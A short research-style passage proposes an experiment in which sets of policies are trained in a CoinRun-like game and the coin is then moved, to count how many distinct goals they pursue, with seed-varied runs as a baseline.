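Nobody seems to have directly measured how often a degenerate set is mistaken for a list of alternative hypotheses. Researchers could do so with a simple experiment. They would train sets of policies with several diversity methods in a game like CoinRun, always with the coin at the end, and count how many policies are distinct under each diversity measure. Then they would move the coin and count how many different goals the policies pursue. Ordinary training runs with different seeds would provide the baseline. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, one run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics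 processor, so a hundred baseline runs would take less than three days.
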